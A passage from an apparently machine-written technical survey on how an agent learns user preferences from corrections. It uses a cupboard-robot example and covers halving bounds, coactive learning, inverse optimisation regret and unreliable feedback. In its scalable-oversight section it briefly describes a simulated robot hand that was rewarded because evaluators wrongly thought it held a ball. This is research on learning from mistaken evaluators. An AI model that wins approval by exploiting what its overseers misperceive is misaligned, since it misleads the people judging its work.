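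Kim and colleagues assume that the declared limits are true, that the agent knows the environment, and that all rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes the scale. Each new demonstrator then either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator covered and has a low enough limit. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 20 pairs and the new one spends 10% of their time (discounting later steps) on others, a limit below 0.1/20 = 0.005 guarantees that the set shrinks.

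They also show that the agent can sometimes get close to the feasible set that an optimal demonstrator would have given it, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. The demonstrators must be varied enough that, for each seriously wrong reward function, at least one of them is already close to their limit under a right reward function and would exceed it under the wrong one.

Some useless reward functions always remain in their setting. A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal, so it never breaks a limit. Strict corrections rule this one out because they require one action to be better than another, but they don't rule out a reward function in which every difference is a millionth of its true size.

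### Acting on an incomplete answer

The robot may have to act before it has resolved the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. They propose that the robot instead choose the option whose largest loss under any feasible reward function is smallest. They assume that the true reward function is in the feasible set and that the robot has no probabilities for the candidates.

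Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and the robot has to choose between closing the door (C) and emptying the cupboard (F), knowing only that T is better than both. If it chooses C, it could lose almost 1, because C might be worth 0 and F nearly 1. The reverse is true if it chooses F. The robust choice is to toss a coin, which limits the expected loss to 0.5. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the task.

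For the original task, where the robot can sort, the same corrections have an uninformativeness of 0. The measure therefore depends on the agent's task as well as on the corrections it has received. It also separates serious from trivial ambiguity, which Skalse and colleagues' approach doesn't. If the robot knew that C and F differed by at most 0.01, it still couldn't tell which was better, but the choice would hardly matter.

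A coin toss is a poor way to decide what to do with someone's jars, though, so high uninformativeness is better treated as a reason to get more information. Lazzati and Metelli likewise say that if the worst-case loss is too high, the agent should collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. They also developed an algorithm with proven limits on the data and computation it needs, but only for estimating how much better one policy is than another.

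If the task is to report a reward function instead of choosing a policy, the most robust answer may lie outside the feasible set. This is because the answer is a kind of central point, and a set does not always contain its centre. A ring, for example, does not.

### Corrections in different environments

A single correction at a cupboard of jars would settle which of C and F is better. If the robot empties the cupboard and the user says "You should have closed the door", then C is better than F, because the robot could not have reached T.

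In the tournament with eight end states, blocking the favourite changes only the choices on the way to it. One of these now has only one option left, so the user makes at most two new comparisons to establish the second favourite. Repeating this with each new favourite gives the complete ranking after at most 19 comparisons. The robot must recognise the same end states in each version of the task, and the user's preferences must not change between versions. A user who wants the clutter hidden in the kitchen but doesn't mind it in the garage would break the second condition.

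*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave ambiguity that feedback in another would remove. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with the same features and weights in every environment. The agent can learn about a combination of weights only if two possible courses of action differ in the corresponding features. For example, if all possible courses of action make the same amount of noise, no feedback about them will reveal the weight of noise.

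Their corrections are improved versions of a complete course of action, starting from the same state as the robot's own. Such a user could tell the robot that closing the door was better than emptying the cupboard and stopping, which a user who names one action and assumes the best continuation can't do. Even so, Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited corrections leave a larger feasible set than unlimited comparisons between any two courses of action. Shaping helps to explain this, because it changes the total reward of a course of action only by the potential of its starting state, and this cancels when both start in the same place. (If every task starts in the same state, the two kinds of feedback allow the same comparisons, so the result needs at least two starting states.)

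They tested the value of variety on two kinds of small deterministic grid, with 50 layouts of each, ten of which were held back for testing. An algorithm first picked the layouts that would reveal the most new constraints on the weights, then picked the feedback to give in each. When it used only corrections, it picked about seven layouts on average. The learned rewards led to no regret on the held-back layouts of one grid and almost none on the other. The same amount of feedback picked at random across layouts led to more regret. But the algorithm stood in for a teacher who already knew the right weights, never made mistakes and could choose the layouts, whereas a user at home doesn't choose which cupboards the robot will come across.

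### Shared features

Features can also help within a single environment. Suppose the robot assumes that the reward for a step depends only on how the room looks afterwards. E and F look the same, so emptying the cupboard must earn the same reward as stopping. This rules out all three reward functions in the table, but it doesn't determine what to do with the jars. If a tidy cupboard earns 10 and a closed door earns 5, rewards of 0 and 4 for contents on the floor both explain the corrections. The robot should close the door on the jars if that reward is 0, but empty the cupboard if it is 4.

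*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also uses a weighted sum of features and narrows down the weights by asking for preferences. The weights consistent with the answers form a *polytope*, a region with flat sides, so some ambiguity usually remains here too.

Features only help if they include what the user cares about. With the camera that can't distinguish tins from jars, the corrections might contradict each other, or they might be consistent and lead the robot to confidently learn the wrong weights.

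### Prior beliefs

The robot could start with beliefs about what people usually want. Suppose it believes that, among people who like a tidy cupboard best, nine in ten prefer hidden clutter to contents on the floor. Truthful corrections at sortable cupboards are equally likely from both groups, so by Bayes' rule the odds stay at nine to one however many corrections the robot receives. It will therefore close the door on the jars, which is wrong for one in ten of these users, and no correction from such a user at a sortable cupboard will change what it does.

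A prior therefore gives the robot a reasonable guess, but the corrections still leave the same things ambiguous. The prior also needs a source, such as other users, and the robot then has to assume that the new user resembles them.

### Questions the agent chooses

The robot could ask instead of waiting for the right cupboard. Anand and Saisubramanian have the robot group states by their features and ask more questions in groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. The robot also chooses the form of each question, weighing how much it expects to learn against the user's effort and the chance of getting an answer. They assume that answers are immediate and accurate, that the robot already knows which kinds of question the user is willing to answer, and that states with similar features have similar side effects.

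Choosing good questions doesn't help if their format can't make the needed comparison. One of the formats asks the user to pick the safer of two actions in the same state, which is the comparison a correction already makes. In the original cupboard world, no question in this format compares C with F.

Feedback with severity labels could let the robot compare outcomes from different states. For example, the user might call the harm from closing the door mild and the harm from stopping in E severe. This comparison works only if the user means the same thing by "mild" and "severe" in both states and is rating the outcomes themselves.

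The robot could also ask directly: "If I couldn't sort these things, would you rather I left the door closed?" The user then has to imagine a situation that hasn't happened, and the robot has to know that it is missing this comparison.

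## How does an agent learn from corrections, and how many does it need?

Corrections don't reveal all of a user's preferences, but an agent can stop making mistakes without knowing them all. The number of corrections it needs depends mainly on how many possible sets of preferences it considers at the start, and on whether the user names the best action or only a better one.

### Voting among candidates

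Suppose the agent has a finite list H of candidate utility functions, one of which is the user's. Suppose also that the user corrects every suboptimal action and is never wrong, and that no two actions tie for best. In any state, the best action under a candidate is the one whose best continuation has the highest utility under that candidate. The agent takes the action that is best under the most candidates. This procedure adapts the halving algorithm, a standard method in learning theory, to learning from corrections.

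If the user names the best action b after the agent took a, the agent can delete every candidate that didn't recommend b. Since a had at least as many votes as b, at most half of the list remains. The user's true utility function recommends b, so it stays on the list. After m corrections, the list therefore has at least one candidate and at most |H|/2^m, which means that

m ≤ log₂|H|

With a million candidates, the agent needs at most 19 corrections in its whole lifetime, however many states it visits.

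If the user names only a better action, the agent learns that a wasn't the best, so it can delete every candidate that recommended a. With k available actions, the most popular one has at least 1/k of the votes. After m corrections, at most |H|(1 − 1/k)^m candidates remain. This is no more than |H|e^(−m/k), so

m ≤ k ln|H|

With a million candidates and 30 actions, the limit rises from 19 to 414 corrections. The agent will often need fewer, because it can also delete candidates that recommended some third action but ranked a above b.

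Learning can be much slower when users name only a better action instead of the best one. Suppose there is a single state with 30 actions, and the agent has 30 candidates for what the user values. Each candidate has a different favourite action, but they all rank the other 29 in the same order. The candidates' vote is tied, so with bad luck the agent starts with the action at the bottom of that common order. A user whose favourite is at the top could then recommend the next action up each time, and the agent would need 29 corrections, compared with one if the user named the best action.

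An agent could also remember which actions the user has rejected in each state, without keeping a list of candidate utility functions. With 100 states and four actions in each, it might need 300 corrections, or 100 if the user always named the best action. With a list of a million candidates, it would need at most 55, or 19 if the user named the best action, because a correction in one state also removes candidates that would have caused mistakes in others. This advantage depends on the user's utility function being on the list. If it isn't, the agent may delete every candidate.

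### Two corrections at the cupboard

In the cupboard example, H can be the six possible orderings of the tidy cupboard T, the hidden clutter C and the contents left on the floor F. The number of corrections is a whole number no greater than log₂6, which is about 2.58, so the robot needs at most two.

At the start, emptying the cupboard is best under the four orderings that rank T or F highest, and closing the door is best under the other two. The robot empties the cupboard. In state E, sorting is best under three orderings and stopping is best under the other three. Suppose the robot breaks the tie by stopping.

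A user with the ordering T, C, F has no objection to the first action, but says, "You should have sorted." This leaves three orderings:

- T, C, F;
- T, F, C;
- C, T, F.

At the next cupboard, the robot empties by two votes to one and then sorts unanimously. It never needs another correction from this user.

A user with the ordering C, T, F may have to give the full two corrections, first "You should have closed the door" and then, if the robot stops in E, "You should have sorted."

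The robot that works for the first user still has C, T, F on its list. According to that ordering, it should be closing the door, but the majority always outvotes it. (The robot could delete it if it were sure that the user comments on every mistake, since the user didn't object to emptying. The bounds don't rely on conclusions from silence.)

### From a list to weights

In larger worlds, the list of candidates soon becomes too long. If utility is a weighted sum of ten features and each weight can take 100 values, there are 10²⁰ candidates. The robot would need at most 66 corrections from a user who names the best action, which is reasonable, but counting 10²⁰ votes is impractical. The maximum number of corrections grows linearly with the number of features, while the number of votes to count grows exponentially.

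Practical methods therefore keep a single estimate of the weights and update it after each correction. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced one such method for systems like search engines, and researchers have since applied the idea to robots and language models.

In coactive learning, each round has the same steps:

1. The system sees a context x, such as a search query.
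2. It presents an object y, such as a ranking of web pages.
3. The user returns an object ȳ that is somewhat better, but not necessarily the best.

If a search engine shows pages A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D, the system infers that the user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. For an agent, the context is the state, the presented object is the action it took, and the returned object is the action the user said it should have taken.

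The utility of an object is w\*·φ(x,y), where φ(x,y) lists its features and w\* contains the user's weights. The system knows φ but not w\*. Its algorithm, the *preference perceptron*, starts with all weights w at zero and always presents the object with the highest score w·φ(x,y). After each piece of feedback, it adds the features of the better object and subtracts those of its own:

w ← w + φ(x,ȳ) − φ(x,y)

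### An update worked through

In this invented example, each action ends the task, so the user and the robot can't disagree about what comes next. The features are whether the cupboard ends up in order and how many hours the robot takes. The user's true weights are 3 for order and −1 for each hour.

| Action | Order | Hours | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sort by type | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
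| Sort alphabetically | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With weights of (0, 0), every action scores 0. Suppose the robot closes the door and the user says, "You should have sorted by type." The difference in features is (1, 0.5), so the new weights are (1, 0.5). The robot has correctly learned that order is good, but it has also mistakenly learned that taking a long time is good, only because the better action took longer.

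The next day, sorting alphabetically scores 2 and sorting by type 1.25, so the robot spends two hours sorting alphabetically. The user again says that it should have sorted by type. The difference is now (0, −1.5), which changes the weights to (1, −1). Sorting by type now scores 0.5, closing the door 0 and sorting alphabetically −1, so the robot sorts by type.

Then the robot reaches a fuller cupboard, where the only way of sorting takes an hour and a half. Sorting it is worth 1.5 to the user, but the robot scores it at −0.5 and closes the door. The correction changes the weights to (2, 0.5), so the robot again gives longer jobs higher scores and goes back to sorting alphabetically at the first cupboard. A fourth correction changes the weights to (2, −1), and the robot now makes the right choice at both cupboards.

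The preference perceptron can repeat a mistake the user has already corrected, which the voting agent never does. But the perceptron stores only two numbers, and each update takes a couple of additions.

### How much value can the robot lose?

The guarantee for coactive learning depends on how helpful the feedback is. Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback *strictly α-informative* if it always recovers at least a fraction α of the possible improvement:

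U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α(U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y\* is the best object and α is between 0 and 1. If the robot closes the door, it misses a possible gain of 2.5. A user who names sorting by type recovers all of that gain, so α is 1, while one who names sorting alphabetically recovers 1 of the 2.5, so α is 0.4. The algorithm doesn't need α as an input. When the feedback falls short of this standard, a slack term ξ measures the shortfall.

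Let R be the greatest length of any feature vector, and let ‖w\*‖ be the length of the vector of true weights. The average regret over T rounds is then at most

(1/αT) Σξ + 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T)

With strictly α-informative feedback, the slack terms disappear and the average regret shrinks towards zero. This regret is measured in utility, even though the system never observes a utility value.

The proof compares two ways of measuring how far the weights have moved. Write δ for the difference φ(x,ȳ) − φ(x,y) in a round.

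1. An update changes the squared length of w by 2w·δ + ‖δ‖². The system presented the object with its own highest score, so w·δ can't be positive. The length of δ is at most 2R. The squared length therefore grows by at most 4R² per round, and after T rounds w is no longer than 2R√T.
2. Each update changes w\*·w by w\*·δ, which is exactly the improvement in utility that the user offered. So after T rounds, w\*·w equals the sum of all these improvements.
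3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w\*·w is at most ‖w\*‖ times the length of w. The improvements therefore add up to at most 2R‖w\*‖√T.
4. With strictly α-informative feedback, the total regret is at most 1/α times the total improvement. Dividing by T gives the average.

If the user could keep offering large improvements, w would grow quickly in the direction of w\*, but the first step shows that w can grow only slowly.

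In the cupboard example, R is √5 and ‖w\*‖ is √10, so 2R‖w\*‖ is about 14.1. To guarantee an average regret of 0.1, the robot needs 20,000 rounds if α is 1, and 125,000 if α is 0.4. These are worst-case figures. The robot in the example lost 7 in total over its four mistakes.

The first three steps also limit the number of corrections. Only rounds with a correction change the weights, so T can be replaced with the number of corrections M. If each correction improves utility by at least g, then Mg ≤ 2R‖w\*‖√M, so

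M ≤ (2R‖w\*‖/g)²

In the example, the smallest improvement was 1.5, which gives a limit of 88 corrections. Without a minimum improvement, there is no such limit, because the robot could keep making smaller and smaller mistakes.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general. In their construction, each round depends on a feature that has never mattered before, so earlier feedback is useless. The construction therefore needs as many features as rounds. More recent work shows that an agent that deals with the same few dozen features for years, such as a household robot, can do much better.

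### Clicks, web pages and films

Coactive learning assumes that the object a user returns is better than the one the system presented. To test this, Shivaswamy and Joachims used an earlier study in which 16 students answered ten questions using Google. They made a "corrected" ranking for each query by placing the results a student had clicked above the others, and five people judged how relevant the results were. The corrected ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the clicks hadn't changed the ranking. The pattern was similar when the experimenters had secretly reversed Google's top ten results or swapped the top two. But the students were looking for answers and weren't trying to teach the system.

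The learning experiments used real data with simulated users. In one, the system ranked web pages from a Yahoo! dataset with relevance ratings from zero to four. In the other, it recommended films using a million MovieLens ratings. The experimenters constructed film features from half of the 6,040 viewers and tested the system on the other 3,020. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) reports a longer set of these experiments.

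With strictly α-informative feedback, regret usually fell substantially within tens or hundreds of rounds. The theoretical limit on regret is ten times higher when α is 0.1 than when it is 1, but the actual difference was much smaller. On web search, this was partly because the simulated user could give better feedback than α required.

In web search, the preference perceptron needed fewer than 100 rounds to match what a competing algorithm achieved after about 28,000, even though the competitor used the best of 25 parameter settings, chosen in hindsight. The competitor constructs both options itself and learns only which one the user prefers. It tried changes in random directions, whereas the user's feedback to the preference perceptron already pointed in a useful direction. This is good evidence that letting the user name the alternative helps, though an agent that chose its questions more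 cleverly would presumably have done better than this competitor.

In web search, regret didn't approach zero when the feedback came from the relevance ratings, because no weighted sum of the features fits those ratings perfectly. A simulated user who searched the top 25 pages for better ones led to slightly worse results than one who searched only the top ten. The ratings are noisy, so a user choosing from more pages was more likely to pick one whose rating was too high.

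### Showing the whole solution after a surprise

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) counts mistakes directly. The agent works for the same person on a series of tasks. Each task has a known reward, such as one for parallel parking. The person also has hidden rewards that apply to every task, such as one for not boxing in the neighbours' cars. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If that policy is worse than the best policy by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates the best policy.

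With d unknown weights, each between −1 and 1, their algorithm guarantees at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

surprises, which is of order d² log(d/ε). For ten weights and an ε of 0.1, this is 1,064. The tasks can come in any order, and even an adversary who picks them to cause trouble can't exceed the limit.

The algorithm encloses all the weights that are still possible in an ellipsoid, which is a stretched ball in d dimensions, and acts as if the weights at its centre were correct. When the user makes a correction, the demonstrated policy is better than the agent's by more than ε under the true weights, but no better under the central weights. The true weights must therefore lie on one side of a flat cut through the centre. The agent discards the half on the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that remains.

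Each cut reduces the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), or about 4% with ten weights. The algorithm never discards weights that are within ε/2 of the true ones in every coordinate, so the volume can't fall below a fixed minimum. Comparing the starting volume with this minimum gives the limit on the number of surprises.

Amin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm can face on the order of d log(1/ε) surprises. Their adversary tests one weight at a time. It sets each task's reward so that the correct action depends on whether the weight is above or below a threshold, with both equally likely. The agent is wrong about half the time and learns only which half of the range the weight is in. The algorithm's guaranteed upper bound is larger than this lower bound by roughly a factor of d.

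### A demonstration answers more than a named action

A demonstrated policy contains far more information than a correction such as "You should have emptied the cupboard". Amin and colleagues show this with a case in which the agent can choose its own tasks. In every state, the agent can either stay put or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. The best policy is to stay wherever the total reward is positive, so one demonstration shows, for every state at once, whether the hidden reward is above a level the agent picked. The agent can halve the range of possible rewards each time and learn every hidden reward to within 0.01 after seven demonstrations, whether there are ten states or a million. An agent that learned about only one state at a time would need 700 answers for 100 states.

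Amin and colleagues also consider a more modest form of feedback, close to a correction, in which the person shows what to do from the state where the agent took a clearly suboptimal action. A demonstration from the beginning of the task might never reach that state. In an environment with chance, a single demonstration might be unrepresentative, so the agent has to combine many of them before each cut. This shouldn't be necessary in a deterministic environment, where the same policy always produces the same path.

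A correction gives only the first step of such a path. If the user had demonstrated emptying and sorting, the robot could have made a flat cut through its ellipsoid and discarded half. After "You should have emptied the cupboard", it can't safely do so, because the user may prefer either T or F to C.

The robot can avoid this problem by learning the end of the task first. Once the user has said "You should have sorted", the robot can infer that T is the best continuation after emptying, so the earlier correction also becomes a flat cut. The voting agent doesn't have this problem because it computes the best continuation separately for each candidate.

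### How low can the total loss go?

Since 2025, several papers have greatly improved the guarantees for a closely related problem, *online inverse linear optimisation*. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a junior doctor who learns from a senior one. For each patient, the junior doctor recommends one of the available treatments, then sees which one the senior doctor chooses. The senior doctor weighs factors such as effectiveness, side effects and cost, but never explains how.

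Each treatment is a vector of d features, and its value is a weighted sum of those features with hidden weights w\*. The regret is the total difference in value between the senior doctor's choices and the junior doctor's recommendations. Both w\* and the feature vectors have length at most 1, so a single mistake adds at most 2 to the regret.

*Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) describes the problem as learning a person's internal preferences from their choices, and traces the first regret bound to Bärmann and others (2017). That bound grows in proportion to √T, as the total regret does in coactive learning. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) achieved a bound proportional to d ln T, which grows very slowly but without limit, using an algorithm whose work per round doesn't increase over time.

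In 2026, several papers removed the dependence on T altogether, so the total loss stays finite even if the agent works for ever.

| Work | Limit on total loss | With 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 12√3·d | about 2,080 |
| Sakaue, randomised method | 2²¹·√d on average | about 21 million |
| Gupta and colleagues | 12.75√d | about 128 |
| Unavoidable for any learner | √d | 10 |

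Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, keep an estimate of the weights and move it towards the features of the better option, much as the preference perceptron does. But they take shorter steps in directions where the agent has already received feedback. In the cupboard example, the weight for hours would swing less with each correction that involved hours. Their proof shows that the squared lengths of all the steps, suitably measured, add up to a fixed total. (An AI system called Cogentic, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the main result from a single prompt, and the human authors checked the proof.)

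Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, was the first to prove a bound proportional to √d. This is the slowest possible growth, but the constant is about two million, which Sakaue didn't try to reduce. The bound is smaller than Cai and colleagues' only when there are more than ten billion features, and the algorithm has no proven practical limit on its computing time.

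Gupta and colleagues then achieved the same order with a small constant and a reasonable amount of computation. They found that permanently shortening the steps makes an algorithm too cautious. In their method, feedback in some direction shortens later steps in that direction only until the estimate has moved far enough from where it was when the feedback arrived.

The lower bound of √d comes from d rounds that each depend on a different feature. In each round, the learner chooses between +1 and −1 of that feature. The feature's hidden weight is 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so the learner is wrong half the time and loses 2/√d when it is. Over d rounds, the total loss averages √d, whatever the learner does.

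### Using these bounds for corrections

The standard problem assumes that the expert always picks the best option, but a user who corrects the agent may name only a better one. Cai and colleagues point out that their proof requires only that the expert's choice be at least as good as the agent's recommendation in every round, and the same is true of the proof by Gupta and colleagues. A truthful correction meets this condition. Regret then means the loss relative to the action the user named, rather than to the best action.

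Coactive learning assumes that every correction recovers at least a fraction α of the possible gain. If the user also corrects every suboptimal action, the agent's total loss relative to the best actions is at most 13√d/α, where d is the number of features. With 100 features and an α of 0.5, the bound is 260, which equals the loss from 130 of the worst possible mistakes.

In the same units, the preference perceptron's limit is 2√T/α, where T can again count only the rounds with corrections. The newer limit is lower only after about 42 corrections per feature. So with 100 features, the simple method from 2012 has the better guarantee for the first 4,200 corrections or so, and few household users will ever give that many. (This compares only what researchers have proved, and either method may do much better in practice.)

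All of this applies directly if the user is comparing next states or if both actions end the task. For corrections made before the last step, if the user is comparing the best continuation of each action, the robot again has to know what would have followed.

*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) extends the result to users whose choices are sometimes worse than the agent's. If D is the total value that the user's choices lose compared with the best ones, the agent's regret relative to the user's choices is of order √d + d^(1/4)·√D. Larger mistakes by the user therefore slow learning, but the added regret grows only with the square root of D. The agent doesn't have to know D in advance.

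An agent can make infinitely many mistakes, and so need infinitely many corrections, even if its total loss is finite. For example, if it loses 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, its total loss never exceeds 1. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) proves that the number of mistakes is finite, but only under stronger conditions, including that the options are described by whole numbers within a fixed range and that there is always a single best option.

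### Low regret doesn't identify the utility function

None of these guarantees means that the agent has learned what the user values. Cai and colleagues and *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) both note that the familiar ambiguity in w\* remains. Amin and colleagues similarly point out that when the same task repeats forever, the agent can copy the person perfectly after one demonstration and then learns nothing more about the hidden rewards.

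After the two cupboards, the robot's weights were (2, −1), while the user's were (3, −1). The robot chose correctly at both, so the user had nothing left to correct. But if a third cupboard took two and a half hours to sort, sorting it would be worth 0.5 to the user, and the robot would score it at −0.5 and close the door.

Gupta and colleagues' theorem limits how far the estimated weights can be from the true weights, w\*, and shows that low regret requires little accuracy in the weights. If w\* has a length of at most 1, the estimate is always within about 1.46 of it, but the algorithm's starting guess of zero is already within 1.

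The guarantees also assume that the user keeps correcting the agent's mistakes. They cover unfamiliar tasks only because the agent learns from being corrected on them. A robot that has made no mistakes for a year may have seen the same few cupboards every day, and it could still incur most of the loss that the theorem allows. If the user has stopped watching by the time the robot encounters a different cupboard, it can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

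## What if the user is mistaken, silent or influenced by the agent?

The voting agent learns quickly because it treats the user's feedback as always correct. But people misspeak, misjudge what an action would have done, and leave the room. They can also react only to what the agent lets them see.

### Corrections that contradict each other

On Monday the robot closes the door, and the user says, "You should have emptied the cupboard." On Tuesday it empties an identical cupboard, and the user says, "You should have closed the door." On the best-continuation reading, the robot now has two constraints:

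max(u(T), u(F)) > u(C)

u(C) > max(u(T), u(F))

These form a cycle, so no utility function satisfies both. Monday's correction deletes the two orderings with C at the top, and Tuesday's deletes the other four, so the voting agent has no candidates left.

A mistake that doesn't contradict anything is harder to spot. Suppose a user who wants a tidy cupboard accidentally says "You should have stopped." The robot deletes the user's true ordering and starts leaving things on the floor. It learns that something is wrong only when the user objects to that too.

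The Boltzmann choice model still works in both cases because it never reduces a probability to zero. In the earlier example, the tidy user and the user who likes closed doors start out equally likely, and β is 2. Each remark in favour of emptying multiplies the odds of the tidy user by e, or about 2.7, and each remark in favour of closing divides them by e. Monday's correction raises the probability of the tidy user to 0.73, and Tuesday's brings it back to 0.5. After seven remarks for emptying and three for closing, the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, in favour of the tidy user.

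In this model, contradictions are also evidence that the user doesn't care much. A user who is indifferent between T and C gives a contradictory pair with probability 0.25, compared with about 0.20 for each of the other two users. After ten such pairs, the indifferent user is about 11 times as likely as either of them, if all three were equally likely at first.

This conclusion depends on how people make mistakes. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, assume instead that a trainer misjudges an action with a fixed probability ε, however much the choice matters. If ε is 0.2, a contradictory pair has probability 0.16 whether the user cares a great deal or barely at all, so we can't use it to infer the size of the preference. A fixed rate seems right for slips of the tongue, and the Boltzmann model seems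 right for choices between actions the user values almost equally.

Sometimes two contradictory corrections are both right. The user may want the door closed on Tuesdays because guests come then. A robot that treats the contradiction as noise will settle on one action and be wrong either on Tuesdays or on the other days. As with the kicked door, the remedy is to add the missing detail to the state.

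A probabilistic model copes with occasional mistakes, but not with a false belief that leads the user to make the same mistake every time.

### When the user is wrong about the result

Suppose the robot has emptied a cupboard of jars and noticed that the shelf bracket is cracked. If it puts the jars back, the shelf will collapse and the task will end in B, a heap of broken glass. It stops, and the user, who doesn't know about the bracket, says, "You should have sorted."

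As with the gripper that couldn't handle jars, a robot that assumes the user knows what it knows will draw the wrong conclusion, here that u(B) > u(F). Each repetition makes it more confident. It should use the user's expectations instead. Write f̂(s,a) for the state that the user thinks an action leads to. For actions that end the task, the constraint is then:

u(f̂(s,b)) > u(f̂(s,a))

In this case, this gives u(T) > u(F), which is what the user meant. The user has seen the result of the robot's action but has only imagined the result of the action they name, so their mistakes will mostly concern the named action.

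Even with the correct interpretation, the robot can't determine what to do, because it can't reach T at this cupboard and has no information about how the user ranks B and F. Following the correction literally would break the jars. The robot could mention the bracket and see whether the user takes the correction back.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out when a learner can recover someone's values from feedback based on false beliefs. It mentions a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback because they thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it. A learner that knows what they believed can interpret this feedback as approval of grasping.

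In this model, each course of action has a list of true feature strengths, λ, and the evaluator forms a possibly mistaken list, ε (not an error rate here), from what they observe. The evaluator's weights for the features are collected in R. The true value of a course of action is λ·R, but the evaluator scores it as ε·R. The learner knows λ and ε, sees the scores, and has to infer R.

Some ambiguity remains if changing the weights could alter the true value of some possible behaviour without altering any score. It disappears if the true list for every possible behaviour is a weighted sum of the lists that the evaluator had in mind when scoring. Prior knowledge about the weights can also remove it.

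For example, an evaluator scores four blocks of code, only one of which has a security vulnerability, and misses it. The scores then don't depend on the weight for vulnerabilities, so a reward function that favours vulnerable code fits them as well as one that penalises it. If the evaluator also scores a fifth block and notices the vulnerability in it, the scores determine all the weights, even though the evaluator still misreads the earlier block.

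In the cupboard example, too, no correction reveals how bad broken jars are while the user doesn't know about the bracket. If the robot once sorts the jars, the shelf collapses and the user says "You should have left them on the floor", the robot learns that u(F) > u(B). But Lang and Forré's main results assume numerical scores, whereas a correction provides only an inequality, R·(ε(b) − ε(a)) > 0. A finite number of corrections will therefore usually leave a range of possible weights, even if the user notices everything.

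The method also requires the learner to know what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré relax this by allowing a substitute model of those beliefs. The substitute must be able to reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the correct model allows, and it must leave no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they don't test this.

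A robot that has to guess the user's beliefs as well as their preferences can explain "You should have sorted" by supposing either that the user likes broken glass or that they don't know about the bracket. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses the same problem for observed choices. Without further restrictions, behaviour doesn't determine a person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about the results of their actions. The beliefs are easier to infer if the rewards are already known, as when a player gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. So if the robot has learned elsewhere that the user hates broken glass, it can infer from this correction that they don't know about the bracket.

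### Preferences or irrationality?

False beliefs are one of many reasons people's behaviour may not match their preferences. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer who knows everything a person would do could infer that person's preferences. They use the term *planner* for what maps a person's reward function to their behaviour, including all the person's biases.

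They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward function. This is worse than the ambiguity between C and F, because observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help. Whatever policy the robot chooses, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

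A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- the person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit;
- the person wants exactly the actions they take and chooses them rationally;
- the person wants to avoid exactly those actions and always does the opposite of what they want.

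Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image, with the opposite reward function and the opposite planner, that is about equally simple. (These results assume a reasonable programming language. The further claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments.)

A user could have utilities exactly opposite to the tidy user's, expect the robot to finish each task in the worst way by those utilities, and always name the worse action. This user would give exactly the same corrections as the tidy user, so here too, no number of corrections can tell them apart.

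In everyday life nobody would take this possibility seriously, because we assume that people who say "should" are usually trying to name something better. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this *normative assumptions* and argue that people must share them, since people often agree about who is being irrational. They hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice. For corrections, assuming that the user is right more often than not about each pair of actions is enough to rule out the mirror image, but it doesn't help with the cracked bracket, where the user is wrong every time.

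*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests a richer assumption, *resource rationality*, which is that people make good use of limited time and thought. This allows for mistakes and gives more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation, so a robot might trust a considered correction more than a hasty one. Armstrong and Mindermann are more doubtful. They think the idea would be extremely difficult to apply and wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals.

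An assumption about people can be useful without being perfectly accurate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how far someone's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward function is faulty.

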